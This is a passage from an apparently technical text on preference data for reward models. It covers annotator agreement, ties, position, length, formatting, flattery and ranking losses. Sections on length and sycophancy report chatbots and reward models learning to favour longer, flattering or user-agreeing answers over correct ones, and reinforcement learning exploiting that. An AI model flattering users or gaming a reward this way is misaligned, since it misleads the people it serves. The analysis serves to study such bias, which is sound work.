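Professional translators produced a similar result. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three translators judge each machine translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. The researchers converted the error marks into scores and the scores into preferences. Zhao and colleagues also converted experts' ratings of Chinese paintings into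 preferences, using the same pairs the experts had compared directly.

The next table gives the results after this conversion. The measures are weighted kappa for the chatbot answers, Krippendorff's alpha for the translations and Fleiss' kappa for the paintings. All three correct for chance, but alpha and Fleiss' kappa can handle more than two annotators. Since the measures differ, only figures in the same row are comparable.

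| Study | Material | Direct comparisons | Preferences derived from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot answers | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Song and colleagues | Chinese to English | 0.238 | 0.218 |
| Song and colleagues | English to German | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Paintings | 0.373 | 0.306 |

Agreement is higher for comparisons than for ratings in every row, but on text written by AI the difference is about 0.02 or less. The advantage is clearer for paintings, where all five experts agreed on 42.4 percent of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7 percent when Zhao and colleagues derived the preferences from ratings.

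But the painting study favoured comparisons in two ways. The experts rated all the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, when they knew the paintings better. They also spent about 108 hours on comparisons and only 7 on ratings. Three experts' ratings took perhaps an hour and a half in total and gave an order that correlated at 0.91 with the full panel's ratings. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and correlated at 0.86 with the full panel's comparisons. Three experts naturally resemble a panel of five more than one does, which favours ratings here, but the result suggests that ratings can be the better use of an expert's time.

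In the translation study, translators agreed most when they marked errors with both translations in view, with an alpha of 0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to German. They agreed less when they simply chose the better translation. Comparisons may therefore help more because annotators see two texts together than because they record a choice instead of a score. A developer can get some of that benefit while still collecting ratings. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to rate two answers to the same prompt one after the other, so that the scores would reflect the difference between them.

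Song and colleagues also found that translators comparing two versions side by side agreed most on the shortest passages. The researchers suspect that longer passages make it harder to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities at once. Chatbot answers are usually much longer than the study's passages, which averaged 32 English words for one language pair and 72 for the other.

In at least one study, comparisons produced lower agreement than pass/fail judgments. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, had five annotators judge AI-generated videos. Alpha was 0.494 when they passed or failed single videos on specific criteria, such as physical plausibility, but 0.352 when they compared videos. The researchers attribute the lower agreement to pairs of similar quality, which force people to choose arbitrarily. They didn't test the usual alternative to comparisons, a five-point score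 for overall quality, and they expect people to disagree about its middle points, so their result mainly supports asking narrow questions.

### Ties, chance and discarded labels

Most published figures don't come from matched tests like these, and comparing them across projects is risky.

Ties are one reason. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people called two answers equal in 30.9 percent of direct comparisons and gave them equal ratings in 40.8 percent of cases. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, cites a 2023 result in which people agreed on about 63 percent of comparisons with ties included and 81 percent without them. Dropping ties removes many of the closest pairs. Forbidding ties, as HelpSteer2-Preference did, keeps those pairs in the data but makes annotators guess.

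Chance also affects raw agreement. Lian and colleagues' annotators agreed on 77.3 percent of pass-or-fail judgments and 54.7 percent of comparisons, but the kappas reported with those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 55 and 30 percent, so the difference is partly due to chance. Kappa can't be calculated if all annotators give every item the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 400 cases and marked the user's stated preference as still valid in every one. Their perfect agreement is no evidence that they would have recognised an invalid preference.

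The largest distortion comes from discarding labels. HelpSteer2-Preference shows how large it can be, because Wang and colleagues report agreement at each stage:

| Weighted kappa | Helpfulness ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial or raw labels | 0.465 | 0.489 |
| After removing outliers and wide disagreements | 0.791 | 0.843 |
| After also removing near-ties | – | 0.878 |

For the comparisons, they kept the three most similar labels for each pair of answers, then dropped the 10 percent of pairs whose three labels were still more than two points apart. This raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Dropping the 22 percent of remaining pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

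The ratings went through a similar process. Kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 through clearer guidelines, human reviews, the removal of unreliable annotators and the selection of the three closest labels. Dropping about another 10 percent of the data, on which annotators disagreed widely, raised it to 0.791. In total, the team and its contractor excluded about half of all annotations.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agreement is stronger on comparisons (0.878) than on ratings (0.791). But the comparison figure leaves out middling cases, while the ratings figure includes them. With those cases included, agreement on comparisons is 0.843, which is a closer match for the ratings figure. Even 0.843 is too favorable to comparisons, because a two-point limit on disagreement is stricter on a scale from −3 to 3 than on one from 0 to 4.

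Keeping only the items on which annotators roughly agree can produce a high weighted kappa even from random labels. Suppose three people label everything at random, and a project keeps only the items on which their labels are at most two points apart. On the five-point rating scale, 52 percent of items remain, with a weighted kappa of 0.50. On the comparison scale, which has no zero, 28 percent remain, with a weighted kappa of about 0.8. The real annotators' labels were far from random, since about 90 percent of pairs passed this test. But the filter still raises kappa more for comparisons than for ratings, so the fairest figures to compare are 0.465 and 0.489. These are almost equal, and the 0.465 dates from before the guidelines improved.

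Agreement is even higher in newer data sets after the same kind of filtering. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators and reported a weighted kappa of 0.890. That figure includes near-ties, so it should be compared with 0.843 for HelpSteer2-Preference, not the 0.878 in their table.

Weighted kappa was 0.896 for general questions and 0.857 for the multilingual part, but the multilingual annotators probably didn't disagree more than the others. The annotators of general questions gave strong judgments more often, perhaps because their employer trained them to, and this raises weighted kappa by increasing the disagreement expected by chance. The average squared gap between two annotators' labels, calculated from kappa and the published spread of the labels, was about 0.9 in both parts.

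HelpSteer2-Preference offers one piece of evidence for comparisons that doesn't depend on kappa. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases, so comparisons can reveal differences that a five-point scale misses. Some of this consistency is due to chance, since three annotators choosing at random would all pick the same answer a quarter of the time.

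The two formats also agreed much more closely in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the correlation between preferences and rating gaps was 0.90, than in Dsouza and Kovatchev's student study, where it was 0.55. Averaging several annotators' judgments removes noise, which probably explains much of the difference. HelpSteer2's annotators also rated both answers just before choosing between them, so they could easily make their choices match their ratings.

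### Repeating the same judgment

People who disagree may want different things, or they may simply be inconsistent. Asking the same person twice helps to tell these apart.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one such test. For questions from their own ChatGPT histories, participants compared an answer that drew on personal information with one that didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0 percent. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called their choice much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better.

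The test had only 75 judgments, and even if all of them were independent, the true rate of self-agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent. Changing from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat the choice, so not all of the other 32 percent were reversals. Still, these people agreed with themselves about as often as InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other. If other annotators are similar, a good part of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency, which more labels can average out.

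Zhao and colleagues' painting experts were more consistent. They made the same choice on 78 to 93 percent of repeated pairs, though they may have remembered some, since as few as ten other pairs came in between. Suppose all five experts had the same taste, each was only as consistent as the least consistent of them, and every comparison was a two-way choice of equal difficulty. They should then have agreed unanimously on about 52 percent of pairs. They did so on only 42.4 percent, which suggests real differences in taste.

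Tests of whether people repeat their scores are harder to interpret. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a data set in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. A typical annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more on over half of the pairs of similar prompts they had seen. But the prompts in each pair were not identical, so some of those differences may have been justified.

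In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two AI answers were. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, their two ratings never differed by more than one point. Staying within one point is a more lenient test than choosing the same answer twice, and judging similarity may be easier than judging quality. The evidence so far doesn't show whether people are more consistent when they compare answers than when they score them.

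### What agreement can and cannot support

Comparisons tend to produce only slightly more agreement than scores when the same people judge the same material and researchers reduce both kinds of label to an order. The advantage is clear for paintings, but the only closely matched test on chatbot answers found a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who chooses comparisons for AI answers therefore needs a better reason than agreement, such as their ability to separate two answers with the same rating.

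Some disagreement reflects real differences in preference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators split over length, formatting, personal taste and when a chatbot should refuse a request. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement they filtered out of HelpSteer2 may reflect such preferences rather than mistakes. Removing those cases raises kappa but also makes the pooling effect harder to see.

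High agreement isn't a sign that labels are right, either. Dsouza and Kovatchev had language models label their 720 items, using the probability each model assigned to the answers to determine its preference. Most pairs of models agreed with a weighted kappa above 0.8, about twice the figure for the human annotators. Yet the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

Asking annotators to explain themselves may not expose such errors. Wu secretly switched some of the answers participants had chosen, then asked for their reasons. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of 200 switches. One praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. The switch came after the choice, so the original labels may still have been sound. But a plausible written justification, like those Wang and colleagues collected for HelpSteer2-Preference,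 is weak evidence that a label is sound.

The calculation for InstructGPT's labellers has the same limitation, because the equation has a second solution, $p\approx0.16$. Suppose the shorter answer in each of many pairs is better, but annotators share a preference for length and pick the longer answer 84 percent of the time. They will agree on about 73 percent of comparisons, just as often as annotators who pick the better answer 84 percent of the time.

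## Biases and contradictions inside comparisons

Agreement among annotators can't reveal a bias they share, but researchers can expose one by changing something about a pair of answers that shouldn't matter, such as which comes first, and checking whether people's choices change. Many studies only look for features that are consistently more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. This is weaker evidence because people may prefer longer answers, for example, for their completeness rather than their length.

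### Position

Suppose annotators read two answers in turn, and the later one makes a stronger impression. In the Bradley–Terry model, this adds a constant $\beta$ to the log-odds of the answer in second place. If A comes second, then

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = r_A-r_B+\beta,$$

and if A comes first, $\beta$ counts against it. Let A be better by a reward gap of 1, and let $\beta$ also be 1. The gap that a reward model learns then depends on where A appeared during labelling:

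| Position of A | A's share of wins | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always second | 88.1% | 2.00 |
| Always first | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| Random | 69.0% | 0.80 |

With random placement, A's share is the average of 88.1 and 50.0 percent, and ln(69.0/31.0) is 0.80.

A fixed answer order does the most damage. A project that always puts a new chatbot's answers second will double a true gap of 1 in that chatbot's favour, and will find a gap of 1 between two equally good chatbots. Randomising the order removes this directional error, because equally good answers then each win half the time. The bias still shrinks a gap of 1 to 0.80, much as random slips do.

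Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this compression in *OSCAR*. For answers of nearly equal quality, the fitted gap is about $1-D^2$ times the true gap, where $D$ is the difference between the two positions' shares of wins when the answers are equally good. In the example, second place wins 73 percent of such pairs and first place wins 27 percent, so $D$ is 0.46 and the gap shrinks to about 79 percent of its true size. If one position wins 90 percent of such pairs, the gap shrinks to 36 percent. The team tested the formula on 15 AI judges, which are language models used as annotators, and the measured shrinkage closely matched the prediction.

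Compression does little harm if it affects every pair equally, because the answers stay in the same order. But annotators may rely on position more when answers are long, which would shrink the gaps between long answers more than those between short ones. Position bias can also make a discerning annotator look careless. When Liu and colleagues accounted for this bias, the set of three judges that seemed least sensitive to quality changed in three of four data sets.

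Including $\beta$ in the model and estimating it along with the rewards corrects the bias. This requires a record of which answer came first, which projects lose if they store each pair only as "preferred" and "rejected".

The largest position effect in human choices comes from Copilot Arena, an add-on that shows programmers two AI completions of their code, one above the other in random order. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users chose the top completion 86 percent of the time. Accepting it took one key (Tab), while accepting the bottom one took two (Shift and Tab). The median time to accept was six seconds for the top completion and nine for the bottom. The researchers conclude that choosing the top one wasn't automatic, though six seconds doesn't prove that people read both. An 86 percent share means that $D$ is at least 0.72, so measured gaps between similar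 completions should shrink to about half their true size or less. The team's ranking of AI models from these votes has no term for position, so it probably understates the differences between models.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses a different correction. It keeps only the Copilot Arena votes for the second completion, because users may accept the first without looking at the other. Training a reward model on only these votes would overcorrect. A completion shown second has to overcome a handicap to win, and the better completion does so disproportionately often. If the handicap matched the 86 percent figure, the model would learn a true reward gap of 1 as about 1.7.

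A reward model scores one answer at a time and never receives the order, so it can't learn to favour a position directly. It can inherit position bias only if order correlates with something in the answers, as when one chatbot's answers always come second. Evaluators that read both answers together can learn to favour a position directly. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes one that picked the first answer in both orders for 75.8 percent of pairs, although its training data had the answers in random order. The evaluator scored 94.9 percent on the original test, which always put the preferred answer first.

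### Length and formatting

Annotators can see an answer's length at a glance, but checking whether a long answer is correct takes work, so those short of time may treat length as a sign of thoroughness. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, people chose the longer answer in 60.2 percent of comparisons. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues found shares of 55.7 percent in WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to questions, and 59.6 percent in a set built from upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange.

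None of these figures isolates a bias, because length and content vary together, as *PRIMEAPE* acknowledges. The legal study gives better evidence because it reversed which document was longer.

Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong dependence on length. Singhal and colleagues had their WebGPT reward model score sets of eight answers to the same prompt, and found an average correlation of 0.72 between reward and length. The correlation can be this high even though a 55.7 percent share by itself implies a reward advantage of only 0.23 for the longer answer, because a correlation measures how closely rewards follow length, not how large the advantage is. The model predicted only 61.5 percent of held-out comparisons correctly, so it had probably learned little besides length.

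Reinforcement learning with this reward model then lengthened the chatbot's average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 2 percent of the gain in reward came from better scores among answers of similar length. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded length alone, the resulting chatbot beat the original in 56 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent for the one trained with the learned reward. AI judges decided those comparisons, and they may also favour length.

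Some of this is estimation bias rather than label bias. The reward models' confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the label favoured the shorter answer but the model scored the longer one higher. The labels therefore contained evidence against favouring longer answers, which the models did not learn.

Removing the length imbalance from the data helped only sometimes. The team dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. This eliminated the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but accuracy fell to 52.6 percent on WebGPT, barely better than guessing, and from 70 to 61.9 percent on Stack Exchange. On a third set, with machine-made preferences, the correlation only dropped from 0.67 to 0.62. Adding pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to some other prompt worked better. It cut the correlation to between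 0.35 and 0.43 on all three sets without reducing accuracy, perhaps because such pairs reward relevance.

Formatting causes similar trouble. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on Skywork, a public set of preference pairs, and tested it on RM-Bench. The model scored the correct answer higher in 87.6 percent of "Easy" pairs, where the correct answer had the more elaborate style, and in 70.6 percent of "Normal" pairs, where the styles matched. In "Hard" pairs, where the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, this fell to 42.4 percent overall and 29.9 percent for ordinary chat prompts.

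### Reweighting the training pairs

The same team then tried to remove the bias by changing the loss weights instead of collecting new data. They first measured how each of 74,508 training pairs affected each kind of test pair. To do this, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained reward model. If the versions with a low loss on one training pair also tend to have a low loss on Hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should improve accuracy on Hard pairs. The measure is a covariance,

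$$\chi_{ij}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\ \ell_j-L),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on test group $i$, $\ell_j$ the loss on training pair $j$ and $L$ the average training loss. The researchers chose a target that would raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones, since a reward model that ignores style should do about equally well on both. They solved for the smallest change in the weights that should produce this shift, scaled it up and trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

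Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 points to 56.6 percent, and accuracy on Easy pairs fell by 14.0 points to 73.6 percent. The overall score barely changed. On chat prompts the result was close to ideal, with accuracy of 65.5 percent on Easy pairs, 74.3 percent on Normal pairs and 65.9 percent on Hard pairs. Results on code were almost unchanged.

As a side effect, the new weights lowered accuracy on Easy pairs from 96.3 to 52.2 percent for sensitive-sounding prompts that a chatbot should answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Length and content are closely tied in those pairs, which rightly favor the longer answer, and the new weights had reduced what the model learned from them. Setting the target separately for each subject area gave a smaller gain on Hard pairs (10.2 points) and improved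 the overall score by 1.7 points.

The method has two other weaknesses. About 5.3 percent of the pairs received negative weights, which the team handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, so the new model learned the opposite of those labels. The team also used RM-Bench both to set the target and to test the model. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark that the team consulted when choosing settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the first target and 4.3 with the finer one. The experiment is good evidence that loss weights can make a reward model rely less on style, but not that they improve it overall. The weights do more than penalise length, since reweighting by length alone overshot, making the model more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by much more.

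### Confident tone and flattery

Tone is harder to correct because it affects how people judge the content itself. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues asked people to judge generated answers that varied in assertiveness. People preferred the more assertive answers, and the tone also influenced which errors they reported, so asking annotators to look for mistakes does not fully correct the bias. The researchers also found that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors. They found only preliminary evidence that training passes the bias on by making chatbots more assertive.

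There is more evidence on flattery, or sycophancy, and it has become more mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues tested which of 23 features of the answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data predicted people's choices. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to assess both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched human verdicts on about 92 percent of test items. The paper applied it to three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

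| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference in points, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, where people voted on answers to their own questions and strongly favoured those that endorsed their unsound moral claims. HH-RLHF's paid workers favoured such answers less, perhaps because they were only playing the part of users. A developer can therefore reduce this bias by choosing who judges the answers.

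A reward model could learn to flatter even from labels without any flattery. Suppose the user is right in 80 percent of conversations, and annotators choose the more agreeable answer 70 percent of the time when the user is right and 30 percent of the time when the user is wrong. The agreeable answer then wins 62 percent of comparisons overall. A reward model that can't distinguish these cases will give agreement a bonus of 0.49 in every conversation, including those where annotators prefer a correction. This is estimation bias, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of the same risk.

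It is doubtful that such a bonus explains flattery in finished chatbots. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open chatbots after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and the average change across all nine was close to zero. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the chatbots had learned from example answers. These chatbots learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the study doesn't rule out that reward models favour flattery. But it suggests that cleaning up comparisons won't be enough to get rid of flattery in chatbots.

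### Forced choices between equal answers

Forcing annotators to choose between equally good answers biases the reward model only when they break ties by habit. If they choose at random, the fitted reward gap between the answers is zero.

Suppose 30 percent of pairs are ties, roughly the rate at which people in *Peering Through Preferences* called two answers equal. If annotators who have to choose pick the longer answer in 80 percent of ties, and length doesn't affect their other choices, longer answers will win 59 percent of all comparisons, which is close to the share researchers find in real data. So a data set can show a clear preference for length even if no annotator ever chose a worse answer because it was longer. Unless the reward model can recognise ties, it will add a bonus for length to every answer.

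Answer order may have swayed close choices in HelpSteer2-Preference, which offered no "equal" option. Wang and colleagues report that the second answer won 41.6 percent of pairs and the first 36.5 percent, and nearly three-quarters of that difference came from pairs with only a slight preference. But the ratings also favored the second answers, so stronger chatbots may have written more of them. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) provides cleaner evidence from four AI judges, which compared summaries without an "equal" option. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24 percent of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53 percent for the least consistent.

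Offering a tie solves the annotator's problem but creates one for the loss, since the Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes. A simple approach is to count each tie as half a win and half a loss. The statistician Roger Davidson proposed a fuller model in 1970, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* sets out. If the answers have strengths $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, then

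$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B+\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}},$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Ties are likeliest between answers of equal strength, and the odds among the remaining judgments are the usual Bradley–Terry odds.

The treatment of ties affects the size of the reward gap. Suppose 40 judgments favour A, 20 favour B and 40 are ties. Counting ties as half-wins gives A 60 percent and a gap of 0.41. Davidson's model, fitted to this pair alone, gives odds of 2 to 1 and a gap of 0.69, the same as dropping the ties. In a larger data set with a single $\nu$ for all pairs, an unusually high rate of ties between two responses pulls their rewards together, so dropping the ties would lose information.

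In an alternative model by Rao and Kupper, a win becomes likely only when the reward gap exceeds a threshold. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both models to chatbot training, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that allowing for ties improves preference modelling. The second paper calls for more human data with ties, but projects that forbid ties can't supply it.

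### Cycles

Comparisons can also contradict each other. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. Each answer then wins 70 percent of its comparisons with one rival and 30 percent with the other, an average of 50 percent. The pairwise loss is smallest when all three rewards are equal, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50 percent chance of winning for each answer in every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, while predicting the true win rates would give 0.611.

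Equal rewards are a fair compromise here, but they depend on annotators comparing each pair equally often. If annotators judge A against B twice as often as either of the other pairs, the fitted rewards become 0.16 for A, 0 for C and −0.16 for B. The model then ranks A above C, although C beats A 70 percent of the time. Uneven data can therefore push the reward in an arbitrary direction when preferences form a cycle, which would otherwise only lose information.

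Even one careful person's preferences can form a cycle. Amos Tversky showed this in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) with a series of gambles, each offering a slightly larger prize and a slightly smaller chance of winning than the last. Some people chose the larger prize when the chances were close, but chose the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last. Readers of AI answers could similarly prefer A to B and B to C for better writing, overlooking a small loss of accuracy each time, and then prefer C to A because C is much more accurate.

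How often this happens with AI answers is uncertain, and simply counting cycles would exaggerate it. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with A beating B and B beating C 75 percent of the time, and A beating C 90 percent. If each pair gets one independent vote, the three votes will still form a cycle 11 percent of the time. With three equally good answers, the rate is 25 percent. Cycles are evidence against the model only if they occur more often than it predicts.

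Language models' own choices can form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as a mixture of several orderings, each consistent in itself. A person who judges by accuracy on one occasion and by style on another could produce cycles in the same way. A cycle can also appear when comparisons from three people are pooled, even if each person's ordering is consistent.

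*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no reward model can capture cyclic preferences, so changing the formula that turns rewards into choices wouldn't help. The General Preference Model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses, can represent cycles because it scores pairs of answers instead of single ones. Developers who use it no longer have one number per answer to maximise.

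### Do scores suffer less?

Rating answers one at a time only partly solves these problems. A rating scale allows ties, and a single answer has no first or second place, but a rating may still depend on the answer the annotator read just before. Ratings also can't form a cycle, so they hide cyclic preferences when an annotator really has them.

There is no general reason to expect either ratings or comparisons to be less biased by length, tone or flattery. If an annotator overestimates a long answer by half a point, the error affects both its rating and its comparison with another answer. Comparisons are more biased only if seeing two answers together draws more attention to superficial differences. They could equally be less biased, if seeing a concise answer makes padding in the other one more obvious.

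AI judges show more bias when they compare answers than when they score them separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when chatbots add features that a judge likes but that don't improve the answer. Preferences flipped in about 35 percent of cases when the judge compared answers, and in 9 percent when it scored them separately. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) also argues that pairwise comparisons amplify AI evaluators' biases. Coarse rating scales may explain some of the difference, because a small bias can change the result of a close comparison but leave a score unchanged.

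These results apply only partly to people. AI judges depend much more on position than attentive annotators seem to. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order alone decided between 8 and 84 percent of language models' choices, with a median of 40 percent, whereas annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference favoured the second answer by about five points. AI judges are closer to people in their preference for longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, they chose the longer answer 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for human annotators, although in Hindi people favoured length slightly more than the judges did.

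The limited human evidence on the two formats doesn't show the same advantage for scores. HelpSteer2's annotators favoured the second answer by 5.4 points in their ratings and 5.1 in their comparisons, but their ratings could easily have influenced their comparisons. The findings about AI judges still apply directly to developers who train on AI labels. Lambert notes that many new teams do so because human data is expensive and hard to obtain.

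## How one ranking becomes many weighted comparisons

Annotators can produce comparisons with less effort by ranking several answers at once, because they don't have to start afresh for every pair. To build InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. Labellers could also mark answers as tied, and the team dropped the tied pairs.

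These 36 comparisons contain less information than 36 separate judgments. If a labeller puts A above B and B above C, then A is automatically above C, so rankings, like ratings, can't reveal cycles. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, and 19 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of them. InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts could produce from 198,000 to 1.19 million comparisons, depending on $K$, but the number of rankings stays the same.

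### Grouping the comparisons and dividing the loss

Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all the comparisons into one data set made the reward model overfit, that is, learn peculiarities of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. They attribute this to repetition, because each of nine answers appears in eight comparisons and, after shuffling, can contribute to eight updates in a single pass through the data. This reward model overfitted quickly whenever it saw its data more than once.

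To fix this, they kept all the comparisons from one prompt together as a single item in a training batch. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. The model scored each answer once and learned from all of that answer's comparisons in the same update, which also saved a lot of computation. The team reports much better accuracy on held-out comparisons as a result.

They also divided each prompt's loss by its number of comparisons:

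$$L_x=-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{(w,l)}\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the prompt's pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Grouping alone would have stopped the repeated updates. The division has a separate effect, which Lambert points out: prompts with more answers no longer dominate the loss just because they generate more pairs.

The division hardly changes what the model learns unless $K$, the number of answers, varies between prompts. Dividing the whole loss by a constant such as 36 doesn't move its minimum, and Adam, the training algorithm InstructGPT's developers used, takes steps of roughly the same size however the loss is scaled.

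To see how, suppose a reward model can learn only one thing, how strongly to favour the longer answer in a pair. Half the prompts have nine answers and half have four. Longer answers win 70 percent of comparisons on the nine-answer prompts and 30 percent on the four-answer prompts. With equal weight per comparison, the longer answer's overall share is

$$\frac{36\times0.7+6\times0.3}{42}=0.64,$$

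and the model learns to favour length, with a reward gap of 0.59. With equal weight per prompt, the share is 50 percent and the model learns no preference for length at all. (A real reward model would have to tie the bonus to how much longer an answer is. This changes the size of the effect but not its direction, if answers vary in length about equally on both kinds of prompt.)

Weighting each prompt equally leaves the model's prediction 20 points off on both kinds of prompt. Weighting each comparison equally leaves it 6 points off on the nine-answer prompts and 34 points off on the others. Equal weight per prompt is the better compromise if the chatbot's users send both kinds equally often.

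Unlike overfitting, this estimation bias doesn't come from limited data. It appears because the model can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt. A model that could would learn a 70 percent share for one and 30 percent for the other under either weighting. In a related result, Han and Xu (2023) prove in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* that comparisons from rankings of different lengths still recover the true rewards if the Plackett–Luce model holds and the lengths don't depend on the quality of the answers. The bias is therefore most concerning when $K$ varies with the type of prompt, for instance because labellers rank more answers when the answers are short.

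### How much a long ranking should count

Weights also affect random error, and by that measure InstructGPT's division may reduce them too much. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, recommend giving each comparison from a ranking a weight of 1 divided by the number of answers ranked below the preferred one. In a ranking of nine, the winner's eight comparisons get a weight of 1/8 each, the runner-up's seven comparisons with lower-ranked answers get 1/7 each, and the comparison between eighth and ninth place gets a weight of 1.

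The total is then $K-1$, which is the number of successive choices in the Plackett–Luce model. A nine-answer ranking counts as 8 and a four-answer ranking as 3. Applied to the length example, this gives a result between the other two:

| Weighting | Weight of a nine-answer prompt against a four-answer one | Learned share for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per comparison | 36 to 6 | 64% |
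| Khetan and Oh | 8 to 3 | 59% |
| Equal per prompt | 1 to 1 | 50% |

In one of their simulations, 1,024 people each ranked their top 8 of 128 items, and 81,920 people each picked the better of two. The second group made 91 percent of all the choices but supplied only 7 percent of the comparisons, because every item in a top 8 beats at least 120 others. With equal weight per comparison, the mean squared error was about ten times what it was with the recommended weights, because the long rankings had far more influence than the short ones, although each of their comparisons contained much less new information.

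The difference would be smaller for InstructGPT, whose rankings varied only from four answers to nine. By Khetan and Oh's standard, equal weight per prompt gives the longer rankings too little weight and so wastes some of the labellers' work. But their standard assumes that one reward fits all the data. When it doesn't, as in the length example, the weights also determine which prompts the reward fits best, and statistical efficiency gives no basis for choosing those prompts.

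### Splitting a ranking into all its pairs

The pairwise loss treats comparisons from one ranking as independent, which they aren't. The true rewards still minimize the expected loss if the Plackett–Luce model holds. Each comparison on its own then follows the Bradley–Terry model, whatever other answers are in the ranking, and correlations between comparisons don't change the expected total loss.

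Han and Xu offer another explanation, based on average ranks. When each answer has its own reward, minimising the loss over all pairs makes each answer's expected rank equal its average observed rank. Average ranks are accurate in the long run even though the comparisons behind them overlap.

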